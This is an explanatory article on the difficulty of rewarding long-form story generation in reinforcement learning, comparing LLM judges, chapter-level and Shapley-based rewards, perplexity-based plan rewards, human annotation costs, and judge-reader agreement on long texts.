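Averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every judgment. A judge that favors ornate prose too strongly will overrate an ornate story each time. If such fixed preferences account for 0.03 of the 0.04 in error variance, the correlation can never exceed 0.5, however many judgments the developer averages. This may be close to the usual situation. Rajendhran and colleagues report that their judges' repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation above 0.97, so asking the same judge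 again would change little. They also warn that LLM judges may share blind spots, which would limit the benefit of adding judges from other developers.

A judge can also keep overlooking the same faults. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked a judge to list the contradictions in whole stories of different lengths. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such long texts rather than to better writing.

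They therefore told the judge to read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. To test this, they planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged all 120 in some form. An earlier, weaker judge had caught 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words and only 53% in longer ones. The planted statements were conspicuous, so the test shows little about how well the judge catches subtle errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 25% of consistent control pairs.

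### When the scores converge

The scores within a group may converge during training, which is why Rajendhran and colleagues add a human story to each group. As the scores converge, GRPO's division by their standard deviation amplifies the judge's noise, which stays the same while the real differences shrink. Suppose the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 throughout training. Early on, the true quality of the texts in a group has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 80% of the variance in the reward reflects quality. Later, the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.02, and the share drops to 14%. The advantages are as large as before, so each update changes the policy about as much, but mostly in response to noise. Leaving out the division makes these late updates smaller but no more accurate.

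Even a very repeatable judge can have this problem, because its reliability depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If random variation accounts for 3% of the variance in scores across a diverse collection of stories, it will account for over 40% in a group where the standard deviation of true quality is a fifth as large.

If all the scores are identical, the policy has written the whole group for nothing.

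### The cost of writing every text in full

A policy has to write the 14,000 tokens of a story one at a time, which takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Extra processors can write more stories at once, but they can't write parts of the same story at once. The software also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, which limits how many long texts one processor can work on at the same time. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length quadruples the number of token-to-token comparisons. Wan and Chen cite this quadratic growth in the computation needed for training as a reason not to rely on training models to write ever longer texts in one piece.

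Rajendhran and colleagues ran 160 training steps in about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 18 minutes per step, with requests for stories of at most 4,000 words. They estimate that writing the stories and updating the model on the GPUs cost about $400, while the judge's fees were about $60.

Uneven lengths waste some of this capacity. Suppose seven stories in a group end after 3,000 tokens and the eighth runs to 14,000. At 50 tokens per second, the seven are ready after a minute and the eighth after nearly five, and GRPO can't compute the group's mean until the eighth has a score. Unless the software starts other texts in the meantime, the capacity reserved for the seven shorter stories sits idle for more than three quarters of the time.

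Developers set a maximum length to limit computation, and the software cuts off any text that reaches it. A limit of 14,000 tokens allows about 10,500 words, or fewer if the policy plans first. A story without its last chapter will probably score badly, and plain GRPO then penalizes every token, including those in a good opening.

Language models often miss a long target length on the first attempt, even when they are not being trained. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words and accepted anything within 20% of that. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts were within that range, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. For a 20,000-word target, the shortest acceptable story would take more than 21,000 tokens, and the model's reasoning also had to fit within the 32,768-token output limit.

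### Dividing the score among passages

One remedy is to keep the final score but divide it among the passages that earned it. Researchers call the result a dense reward, because the policy receives many small rewards along the way and not just a single one at the end. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, base the division on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. They treat segments of the text as players. The value of any set of segments is the reward model's score for the text with all other segments blanked out. To find a segment's share, imagine adding the segments in every possible order, note how much the score changes when this one arrives, and average the changes:

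share of segment i = average over all orders of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)]

Suppose a character is an only child in one passage and telephones her sister in another. Each passage would score 2 alone, but together they score 1 because they conflict. Whichever passage is added first raises the score by 2, and the other then lowers it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each passage gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full score of 1. The conflict lowers both shares equally, although most readers would blame the later passage, since the story was consistent until then.

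Cao and colleagues give each share to the policy at the end of its segment. They train with PPO, which can credit a token with the rewards that follow it, so the penalty for a bad sentence no longer has to lower the credit for good sentences after it. The shares always add up to the original score, and the researchers prove that the best possible policy therefore stays the same. The division can only help the model find that policy sooner. The method can't correct errors in the reward model, so if the reward model overrates ornate prose, the best possible policy still writes it.

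On three tasks, they compared the method with a single reward at the end and with a version that spreads the reward evenly over all tokens. The figures are average scores from each task's own reward model, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task and maximum length | Single final reward | Spread evenly | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, 24 tokens | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
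| Summaries, 53 tokens | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Answers to instructions, 256 tokens | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

LLM judges also preferred the new models to those trained with a single final reward, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for answers. Dividing the credit helped on these tasks, but a 14,000-token story is about 55 times as long as the longest of these texts.

The amount of computation is one obstacle to using the method at that length. With 20 segments there are already more than a million sets to score. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that treats groups of neighbouring segments as blocks, so the number of evaluations grows only with the square of the number of segments. For 280 sentences, that still means about 78,000 evaluations per story. Splitting the story into 20 scenes would reduce this to about 400, but all the sentences in a scene would again share one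 reward. Larger segments did work well for the summaries, where phrases gave about the same reward as single tokens and needed 7 GPU hours per 1,000 training steps instead of 48.

The other obstacle is that the Shapley approach scores incomplete texts, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods because they score partial texts, which reward models have not learned to evaluate, yet it presents the Shapley approach as the solution. The problem could be severe in a novel. Blanking out chapter 5 may make chapters 6 to 20 baffling, so almost any middle chapter would appear indispensable, even a dull one. Qualities such as pacing also depend on the proportions of the whole book, and adding up each passage's share of the score doesn't represent them well.

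### Rewarding one chapter at a time

Another approach is to shorten the rollout. If the 14,000-token story has ten equal chapters and each chapter gets its own score, the contradictory sentence makes up 3.6% of the chapter being scored, ten times its share of the whole story. But each chapter still has to fit the rest of the story.

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAGENT, handles this with a record of the story so far. A language model first writes an outline with a word count for each chapter, and the outline then stays fixed. To write a chapter, the model receives the outline and the record but not the earlier chapters, although it can search or reread them. The record lists each character's current situation, past events missing from the outline, and unfulfilled promises to the reader, such as a planted clue. The model updates the record after each chapter. At the end of one story of 110,700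 words, the record held 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open promises in about 18,500 words.

The system works without any training. Wan and Chen compared it with a simpler method in which the same model rewrites a running summary after every chapter. In stories of 100,000 words, the record reduced the judge's count of contradictions per 10,000 words from 11.8 to 7.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 9.4 to 7.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. At 10,000 words, the record helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash but made no significant difference for GPT-5.6 Luna. Running summaries tended to lose exact facts. In one story, Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

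Wan and Chen then used the same procedure for reinforcement learning with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Before training, the untrained model wrote the first nine chapters of each practice story. During training, the policy received a story with zero to nine finished chapters and wrote eight versions of the next one, which formed the group for GRPO. All eight versions continued from the same text, so differences between earlier chapters could not affect the comparison.

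Three LLM judges scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for consistency with the earlier chapters (C), writing quality (Q) and the accuracy of the updated record (S). The reward was

R = ½ × (C + Q)/2 + ½ × S

if the chapter came within 20% of its target length, and 0 otherwise. An attempt also earned 0 if the policy failed to complete the chapter and its update properly. A chapter with 0.4 for consistency, 0.8 for quality and 0.9 for the record earns ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9, or 0.75. The consistency judge could give at most 4 out of 10 to a chapter with an explicit contradiction, so such an error costs at least 0.15 of the possible reward. Half of the reward depends on keeping the record, which is useful for later chapters but isn't something a reader sees.

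When only one attempt in a group earns more than zero, the size of its reward doesn't affect its advantage. If seven attempts earn 0 and one earns 0.3, GRPO gives the successful chapter an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 0.9. Until several attempts in a group meet the basic requirements, the policy learns to meet them but learns nothing about writing well.

Wan and Chen tested the model on 20 prompts for stories of 10,000 words.

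| Training steps | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

The number of contradictions fell by about a fifth, mostly after step 32. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one training run of one model, and the test judge belongs to the same family as the training judges. Wan and Chen make no claim about longer stories. They also didn't train a comparison model on whole-story scores, so the experiment can't show that scoring by chapter caused the drop.

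A chapter's reward also doesn't depend on later chapters. If the policy plants a clue in chapter 2 that makes the ending in chapter 10 work, chapter 2 gets no extra reward. The list of open promises only partly makes up for this, because it can show that a promise was kept but not that the result was worth waiting for. The book's overall shape comes from the outline, which the policy is given and can't improve. The record can also preserve mistakes. In one untrained run, NSTAGENT called the same character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane from chapter 4 onwards. The judge flagged 15 contradictions in that story, compared with 6 in the version written with a running summary.

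### Rewarding plans that predict the next chapter

A third approach uses published novels instead of a judge as the standard during training. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) train a policy to plan the next chapter of an existing book. The plan earns a reward if it makes the author's actual chapter easier to predict.

To measure this, they use a frozen copy of the starting model and compute its perplexity on the real chapter. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about each next token on average. A perplexity of 20 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The improvement from a plan is

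I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

A plan earns 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. Before training, the plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average, so the low first threshold makes it easier for the policy to earn some reward. Because the reward stops rising at 2%, a group in which every plan improves the prediction by at least that much provides no signal.

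This reward avoids some of the problems described above. The same plan always gets the same score, and training doesn't require generating a chapter. The policy writes only its reasoning and the plan, so fewer tokens share the score. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which studies the same task, calls the reward a proxy. The reward is useful only if plans that predict the author's chapter also lead to good new chapters.

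Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, which gave them 1,004 training chapters. For each chapter, the policy received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the full previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to come. After training the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they had the frozen copy write new chapters from its plans. People who worked in creative writing compared these with chapters from other versions of the model, making 20 comparisons for each pair of versions.

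The researchers converted the choices into Bradley-Terry probabilities. Chapters from the trained planner had a 76.5% chance of being preferred to chapters written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of being preferred to chapters based on an untrained model's plans. With only 20 comparisons, the 64.7% could easily be due to chance. Their chance of being preferred to the unplanned chapters was about 80% for creativity and for language, but only 53% for plot and 47% for characters. So there is little sign that the training improved the qualities that hold a long book together.

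The reward tracked human preferences to some extent. Across 60 comparisons, the rank correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the annotators' choices was 0.33. This is below the noisy judge's 0.45 in the earlier example, and averaging repeated scores can't raise it, because the calculation gives the same number every time.

Part of the gap probably exists because the author's chapter is only one of many good continuations, so a plan for a different but equally good turn of events may earn no reward. Perplexity also weights every token equally. A surprising revelation that takes one sentence therefore has little effect on it, while a plan that correctly supplies names and settings can lower it throughout the chapter.

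The largest omission is the structure of the book. The policy receives a sketch of the whole story and a synopsis of the next chapter, and a professional author wrote everything before that chapter, so the policy never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Gurung and Lapata also left the opening and closing chapters of each book out of the data, so the policy got no practice in beginning or ending a story.

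## Why not have people read and score the texts?

Developers build reward models and LLM judges to approximate human readers. Paying people to score every rollout would cost hundreds of times as much as using an automated judge, even in a small training run, and the scores would still be noisy.

### The cost of reading every story

Rajendhran and colleagues trained POLARIS-9B in a run of 160 steps with 8 prompts each. The policy wrote 5 stories per prompt, or 6,400 in total. We assume that the average story had 2,500 words, since the longest requests were for 4,000.

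*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. The calculation below assumes 240 words a minute and pay of $18 an hour, which is what Lei and colleagues report paying their annotators (they give the rate as 18, presumably in dollars like their other costs).

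6,400 stories × 2,500 words = 16,000,000 words

16,000,000 words / 240 words a minute = 66,667 minutes, or 1,111 hours

1,111 hours × $18 = $20,000

That is the cost of one reader per story. Five readers per story would cost $100,000. The LLM judge in the actual run cost about $60, or less than a cent per story. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, and even at 320, a single reading of all the stories would cost $15,000.

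The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the time people need to think about a story and score it. Rajendhran and colleagues paid two annotators $650 in total to rate and comment on 60 texts each. The annotators spent 9.3 and 17.0 hours on this, an average of 13 minutes per text, although some of the texts answered requests for only 500 or 800 words. Each rating cost $5.42, so rating each of the 6,400 stories once would cost about $34,700. The 120 ratings would have covered 3 of the 160 training steps.

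Time is as much of an obstacle as money. The policy changes after every step, so readers would have to score one step's stories before the next step's could be generated. One reader would need about seven hours for the 40 stories in a step, and at 40 hours a week the run would take 28 weeks instead of two days. If forty people each read one story, the step would still have to wait for the longest, which takes about 17 minutes to read at 4,000 words. That would nearly double the 18 minutes that a step took with the automated judge, and all forty people would have to be available day and night for almost four days.

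A reward model avoids this delay, because people label its training texts beforehand. But Rajendhran and colleagues warn that such a model can become less reliable as the policy's texts become less like the ones it was trained on. Keeping it reliable means paying for more labels.

### The cost of reading whole books

These costs rise in proportion to length. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 recent novels that average 121,000 tokens, or about 90,750 words. The table applies the same assumptions to a novel of that length and to a 10,000-word story.

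| Text | One reading | 6,400 texts, one reader each | 6,400 texts, five readers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of 2,500 words | 10 minutes, $3.13 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Story of 10,000 words | 42 minutes, $12.50 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Novel of 90,750 words | 6.3 hours, $113 | $726,000 | $3.6 million |

Reading 6,400 novels once would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The longest novel in the collection, at 397,000 tokens, would take almost 21 hours.

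Yang and Jin consider human annotation impractical at this length, stressing that it is mentally demanding as well as slow. Someone scoring a novel over several sittings has to remember in chapter 30 what happened in chapter 3. The earlier story benchmarks they list for comparison use texts that average between 79 and about 2,500 tokens. A text of even the longest average length takes less than eight minutes to read, so ratings from these benchmarks are weak evidence of how people judge a 10,000-word text.

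### What researchers actually pay for

Published annotation projects involve far less reading than a training run would. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) spent about $2,260 to have experts annotate RealDeepResearch, a dataset of 640 research reports in English and Chinese. Four models wrote the reports for 40 research tasks, using four styles of prompt for each task. The researchers kept the reports in their original Word format so that annotators could also judge tables, figures and layout. The policy in the POLARIS run wrote the same number of texts in 16 steps.

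The cost works out to $3.53 per report, which pays for about 12 minutes at $18 an hour. The reports average 10,131 tokens, and an English report of that length takes about 32 minutes to read once. The experts may have earned less per hour or skimmed some sections, and the Chinese reports may have been quicker to read than English ones with the same number of tokens. Even so, $3.53 probably doesn't pay for a careful reading of a long report.

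To check how well different LLM judges agreed with people, Lei and colleagues had five annotators from a professional annotation company compare each of 300 pairs of responses. Each annotator chose the better response or called a tie, and the majority decided. If each pair totaled 4,000 words, the 1,500 readings would take 417 hours and cost $7,500, or $25 per majority verdict. Qwen-Plus, by contrast, made roughly 12,800 comparisons in a training run (about 400 steps of 32 texts each) for $53.50, or less than half a cent per comparison.

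### How far readers agree

Even careful human ratings can be an unreliable reward. Rajendhran and colleagues recruited four annotators on the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept two based on their practice ratings and written feedback. Both were native English speakers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing, and they completed eight practice texts before the study. They then rated the same 60 texts from 1 to 5, and their overall scores differed by 1.13 points on average.

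Some of the annotators' scores for the same text differed by three points. One annotator gave 5 to a story that turned washing the dishes into an Arthurian quest, and called it gripping. The other gave it 2 because it read like the daydream of a bored dishwasher. A ghost story got 4 from one annotator and 1 from the other, who didn't think it was a ghost story at all. A wedding speech got 5 from one and 2 from the other.

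Cohen's kappa for the overall scores was 0.364, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 5 and 2 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 2. The intraclass correlation for the average of the two scores was 0.538. This estimates the share of the variance in that average that reflects differences between the texts that both annotators recognise. It was higher, at 0.692, for how well a text fulfilled its prompt, and lower for more subjective qualities such as atmosphere.

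The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, shows how many readers a reliable score would need. If one reader's score has reliability r, the average of k similar readers has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With two readers and a result of 0.538, r is 0.37, so almost two thirds of the variance in a single reader's scores is not shared with the other reader. Five readers would reach 0.74, and it would take seven to get above 0.8. Seven readings of every story in the POLARIS run would cost $140,000.

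Two annotators and 60 texts give only a rough estimate, and it may be too optimistic for training. The texts came from three models, one clearly weaker than the others. The stories in a GRPO group probably differ less in quality, which makes both readers' and judges' scores less reliable. The formula also treats every disagreement as error, although two readers can have good reasons for different scores.

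Lei and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.69. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one group scored single texts on a five-point scale and the other chose between two texts. The instructions probably also affected agreement. After a trial round, the researchers told their annotators to focus on whether the content was correct and whether the response used any source material properly. People can agree on that more easily than on whether a ghost story is frightening. Guidelines like these make the labels more consistent partly by narrowing what they measure, so a reward model trained on those labels would learn little about voice or suspense.

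Choosing between two texts also becomes harder as they get longer, because the reader has to keep both in mind. Rajendhran and colleagues had their annotators score each text separately for this reason.

### Supervising a book without reading it

OpenAI tested a way for people to supervise work on texts they don't have time to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model summarises small sections of a book, then summarises those summaries, and continues until a single summary covers the whole book (OpenAI, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021).

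For OpenAI's *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), people wrote example summaries and compared summaries with one another. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples and trained a reward model on the comparisons. People evaluated the summary of a whole book by reading the model's chapter summaries, which took less time than reading the book.

Suppose a novel has 30 chapters of 3,000 words, and the model summarises each in 150 words. Reading the novel takes more than six hours, but reading the 30 summaries takes 19 minutes. Checking one summary against its chapter takes 13 minutes. If people checked every summary, they would read the whole novel between them, so they save time only by checking some summaries and relying on the model for the rest.

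The method made supervision fast, and the model wrote sensible summaries of whole books. The summaries set a new record on BookSum, a benchmark for summarising books, and another model given only the summaries did competitively on a test of questions about books and film scripts. But the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. That figure reflects what GPT-3 could do in 2021, so it doesn't show the limit of the method.

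Chen and colleagues point out, however, that evaluating a long document involves judging its overall organisation, the consistency between its sections, and how fully it covers several subtopics. A person who sees one section at a time can't judge any of these directly, and summaries restore only some of the missing information. Suppose each chapter summary keeps one in five of the chapter's facts, and two chapters contradict each other on a single point. If the model picks the facts independently, the evaluator sees both conflicting statements in only one case out of 25.

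Readers can also miss mistakes in the chapter summaries. If a chapter summary wrongly names the victim's brother as the murderer, a book summary that repeats the error will look accurate to anyone who hasn't read the chapter.

Condensing the text for readers loses more when the policy has written a novel than when it has summarized one. A summary mainly has to get the content right, and a shorter summary can preserve much of that content. A novel also depends on its voice and pacing, and condensing it largely removes both. Ten chapters that each end in a narrow escape might all earn good scores, even though the book as a whole is monotonous. A reader given one full chapter and a summary of the earlier ones could judge the prose properly, but would still miss any contradiction with a detail that the summary left out.

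### Using ratings that readers have already given

Many people have already read and reviewed published books without being paid. Yang and Jin used these existing reviews because new annotation would have cost too much. Their 600 novels were published between 2024 and January 2025, too late for the models they tested to have trained on them. They collected each book's average rating and a total of 340,000 individual reviews from Goodreads, a large book review site. Paying people $18 an hour to do that much reading would cost about $39 million, assuming that every reviewer finished the book.

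Many of the reviews were unstructured, so Yang and Jin had a language model, DeepSeek-v2.5, sort each reviewer's opinions by the aspect of the book they concerned. If the result shared less than 40% of its words with the original review, they had GPT-4o redo it, and they discarded the review if that failed too. Readers mentioned more than 1,000 different aspects, which the researchers grouped under eight headings. Five concern the book itself (plot, characters, writing, setting and themes), and three concern the reader's experience (emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations). The list comes from what readers chose to write about, not from what a developer writing a rubric thinks they care about.

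However, Yang and Jin found that readers who give moderate ratings are less likely to write a review, so a model trained on all the reviews would learn a distorted picture of readers' opinions. Goodreads shows how many times a book received each rating, including ratings without a review, so Yang and Jin dropped reviews until the rest matched each book's distribution of ratings.

Yang and Jin filtered each book's written reviews to match the distribution of its ratings. Suppose half of a book's ratings are three stars, a quarter are five and a quarter are one, for an average of 3.0. Of its 100 written reviews, 60 give five stars, 20 give three and 20 give one, for an average of 3.8. Keeping all 20 three-star reviews, 10 of the five-star reviews and 10 of the one-star reviews restores the average of 3.0 but discards 60 reviews. After filtering, Yang and Jin had 176,000 reviews of 450 books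 to train a model that reviews and scores novels.

They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers. If a reviewer's ratings have mean m and standard deviation s, and ratings across the site have mean M and standard deviation S, a rating x becomes

(x − m) / s × S + M

If the site-wide mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, four stars become 4.8 from a strict reviewer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and 3.2 from a generous reviewer with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula assumes that reviewers differ in strictness and not in how well they choose their books. A reader who is good at picking novels she will love also has a high average, and the formula would wrongly lower her ratings.

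Neither correction deals with the selection that happens before anyone rates a book. People choose books they expect to like, and those who give up after 50 pages may not rate the book at all. A fantasy novel's average rating therefore mostly reflects the views of fantasy readers, and the tenth book in a series gets its ratings from people who enjoyed the first nine. Matching the reviews to the ratings can't fix this, because the ratings come from the same self-selected readers.

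Existing ratings also can't serve directly as rewards, since nobody on Goodreads has read the stories that a policy writes during training. A developer can only use the ratings to train or test an automated scorer, which then learns from published novels but has to judge machine-written drafts. GRPO compares several texts written for the same prompt, while each novel on Goodreads has its own premise and audience. If one novel averages 4.2 and another 3.8, the gap may have little to do with the quality of the writing.

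## How well do LLM judges agree with readers on long texts?

Most of the evidence on how well LLM judges agree with readers comes from short texts. Chen and colleagues found that average answer lengths in seven benchmarks for testing judges ranged from 94 to 446 tokens, or roughly 70 to 335 words. A judge can do well on texts this short without comparing the ending with the beginning. Agreement was lower and more uneven in the few tests on longer texts. On creative writing, the judges that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with people on 51% to 64% of pairs, where guessing gets 50%.

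### Reports, surveys and stories

Chen and colleagues combined six datasets into a benchmark called LongJudgeBench, whose texts average about 9,250 tokens. They made one of the six, the RealDeepResearch reports, and took the other five from earlier projects. People labeled all six datasets. For DeepResearch Bench, for example, three experts scored each report from 0 to 100, and for SurGE, two researchers with peer-review experience ranked four surveys on each topic.

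The eight judges were seven language models, with Qwen3-32B counted twice because it judged both with and without a reasoning phase before its verdict. Each judge worked without aids, with a rubric, with reference material such as a model answer or an expert's report, or with both. The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over the eight judges, except for VerifyBench, where judges decide whether a long piece of reasoning reaches the right answer and the figures are shares of correct verdicts.

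| Dataset | Texts | Mean tokens | No aids | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Chinese research reports | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| RealDeepResearch | Chinese and English research reports | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| SurGE, structure | Computer science surveys | 28,758 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| SurGE, content | The same surveys | 28,758 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | – |
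| VerifyBench | Reasoning with a final answer | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| MA | Medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

The average over all judges and settings was 56.4%, and the best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from random choices, but the comparison is loose. They gave no credit when a judge gave equal scores to two texts that people scored differently, and they counted refusals and prompts that exceeded a model's input limit as errors. A judge can therefore fall below 50% without preferring the worse texts. Some judges did prefer the worse texts, however. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 put only 20% of the survey pairs in the right order for content, and its rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.34 with the experts'.

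Giving the judge reference material seems to help most, raising the overall average from 53.3% to 58.7%. Nearly all of the gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference contains the correct answer and the judge only has to check for a match. Without VerifyBench, the average for the datasets that have references rises only from 52.2% to 54.1%. This is discouraging for fiction, because the creative-writing dataset has no suitable references.

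Rubrics helped a lot on DeepResearch Bench, where the experts had scored the reports on four qualities (comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability). But rubrics lowered accuracy on survey content and on the medical reviews. A rubric and a reference together gave 57.9% accuracy, slightly less than the reference alone.

An LLM judge can overrate an answer of this length. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. Most of the answer, which ran to about 12,000 tokens, explained how to use the software in general, and only a few sentences dealt with the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

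Chen and colleagues tested whether length itself causes the errors by dividing each dataset into quarters by text length and comparing the accuracy of four of the stronger judges across them. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. It peaked in the second-shortest quarter on DeepResearch Bench and followed no clear pattern on the medical reviews. On creative writing it didn't fall, and some judges did better on the longer pieces.

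This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the longer texts in a dataset may also answer harder questions. For creative writing, it also covers a narrow range of lengths. Half of the pieces have fewer than about 2,200 tokens (roughly 1,600 English words), which is below the 2,000-word minimum in *LongWriter-Zero*. The result therefore offers little reassurance that judges agree with readers on 10,000-word stories.

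### Creative writing without obvious faults

The creative pieces come from WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese that *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced. It covers 51 kinds of writing, including fiction, poems, scripts and advertising. It is meant to test taste rather than error detection, so an automated screen first removed texts with objective faults, about 15% of the total. The two texts in each pair are also similar in length.

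Eleven professional evaluators practised with the rubric for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. At least two of three evaluators would agree on most pairs even if they chose at random, so the one-point gap is the stricter condition.

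Chen and colleagues used 263 of these pairs and showed each one to the judges in both orders. Without a rubric, Qwen3-32B agreed with readers most often, at 63.9% when it reasoned first and 61.6% when it didn't. GLM-5.1 reached 59.1%, Qwen3-Max 58.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9%, GPT-5.2 52.7% and GPT-4o-mini 51.1%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about six points, so the lowest may be no better than guessing and the order of the judges in the middle is uncertain. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but made almost no difference on average, with judges scoring 57.7% without one and 57.8% with one.

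Some of the shortfall comes from unstable verdicts. For 62% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position after the two texts were swapped, and each of those pairs counts as half right. If it never called a tie, it must have agreed with the evaluators on about 72% of the remaining pairs. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6% of pairs, but by the same calculation it agreed with the evaluators on just 57% of the rest.

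### Scoring a whole novel

Yang and Jin tested judges on 150 of the 600 novels they had collected, a dataset they call LongStoryEval. They compared the judges' overall scores with each book's average rating on Goodreads. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5, first read complete books that fitted within their input limit of 128,000 tokens. The Kendall correlations with readers' ratings were 0.055 and 0.048. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is

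(1 + Kendall correlation) / 2

so GPT-4o put 52.8% of the pairs of novels in the same order as readers did. Asking the models to summarise the book before judging it didn't help, and they often produced generic criticism that would fit many novels.

Yang and Jin then compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the judge scores each chapter separately, with a summary of the earlier plot for context, and the software averages the scores. In the second, the judge revises its review and scores after every chapter, to imitate a reader whose opinion develops along the way. In the third, a language model condenses the book into a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts of the prose, and the judge sees only these. The costs in the table are for five rounds of scoring on the test set.

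| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Llama 3.1-8B | Cost with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 0.048 | – | – |
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.116 | $416 |
| Running update | 0.109 | 0.116 | 0.067 | $499 |
| Summary | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.124 | $94 |

These correlations are all weak. Even a correlation of 0.152 means the judge put only 57.6% of pairs in the readers' order. If two rankings of 150 books were unrelated, their correlation would fall between about −0.11 and 0.11 in 95% of cases. The better results therefore probably reflect some real agreement, but those for complete books may reflect none.

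The differences between the three methods are too small to trust for any single model, but the running update came last with all six models that Yang and Jin tried. They noticed that if a judge's assessment of the opening chapters was favorable, it tended to stay favorable even when later chapters had problems, and unfavorable assessments persisted in the same way. Small errors could also build up over dozens of revisions.

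At this length, the commercial models' scores also varied considerably from run to run, even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Yang and Jin suspect that a long input gives the model more chances to focus on minor or irrelevant parts of the story, since scores vary less for short stories. The judges tested by Rajendhran and colleagues repeated their scores almost exactly, but on far shorter texts.

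Yang and Jin therefore averaged five runs for each book. The summary method saves money here because all five runs use the same summary, whereas chapter scoring has to process the whole book each time.

### What a summary hides from the judge

Because the judge reads summaries, it misses much of the voice, the pacing and the contradictions between chapters. The excerpts restore some of the prose, but they may not be typical of the rest. Summarising can also change the order of events. Yang and Jin instructed their summariser to keep the original plot structure, because a story told out of sequence reads differently from one told chronologically.

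The results hint that judging from summaries loses information about the quality of the prose. GPT-4o's scores for writing had a correlation of 0.102 with readers' overall ratings when it read chapters, but 0.045 when it read summaries. For DeepSeek-v2.5, the correlation fell from 0.070 to 0.018. With more detailed summaries, written chapter by chapter, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.083. This is weak evidence, because the differences could be due to chance and two of the smaller models showed the opposite pattern. Goodreads also has no separate rating for writing, so a low correlation may only mean that readers care more about plot.

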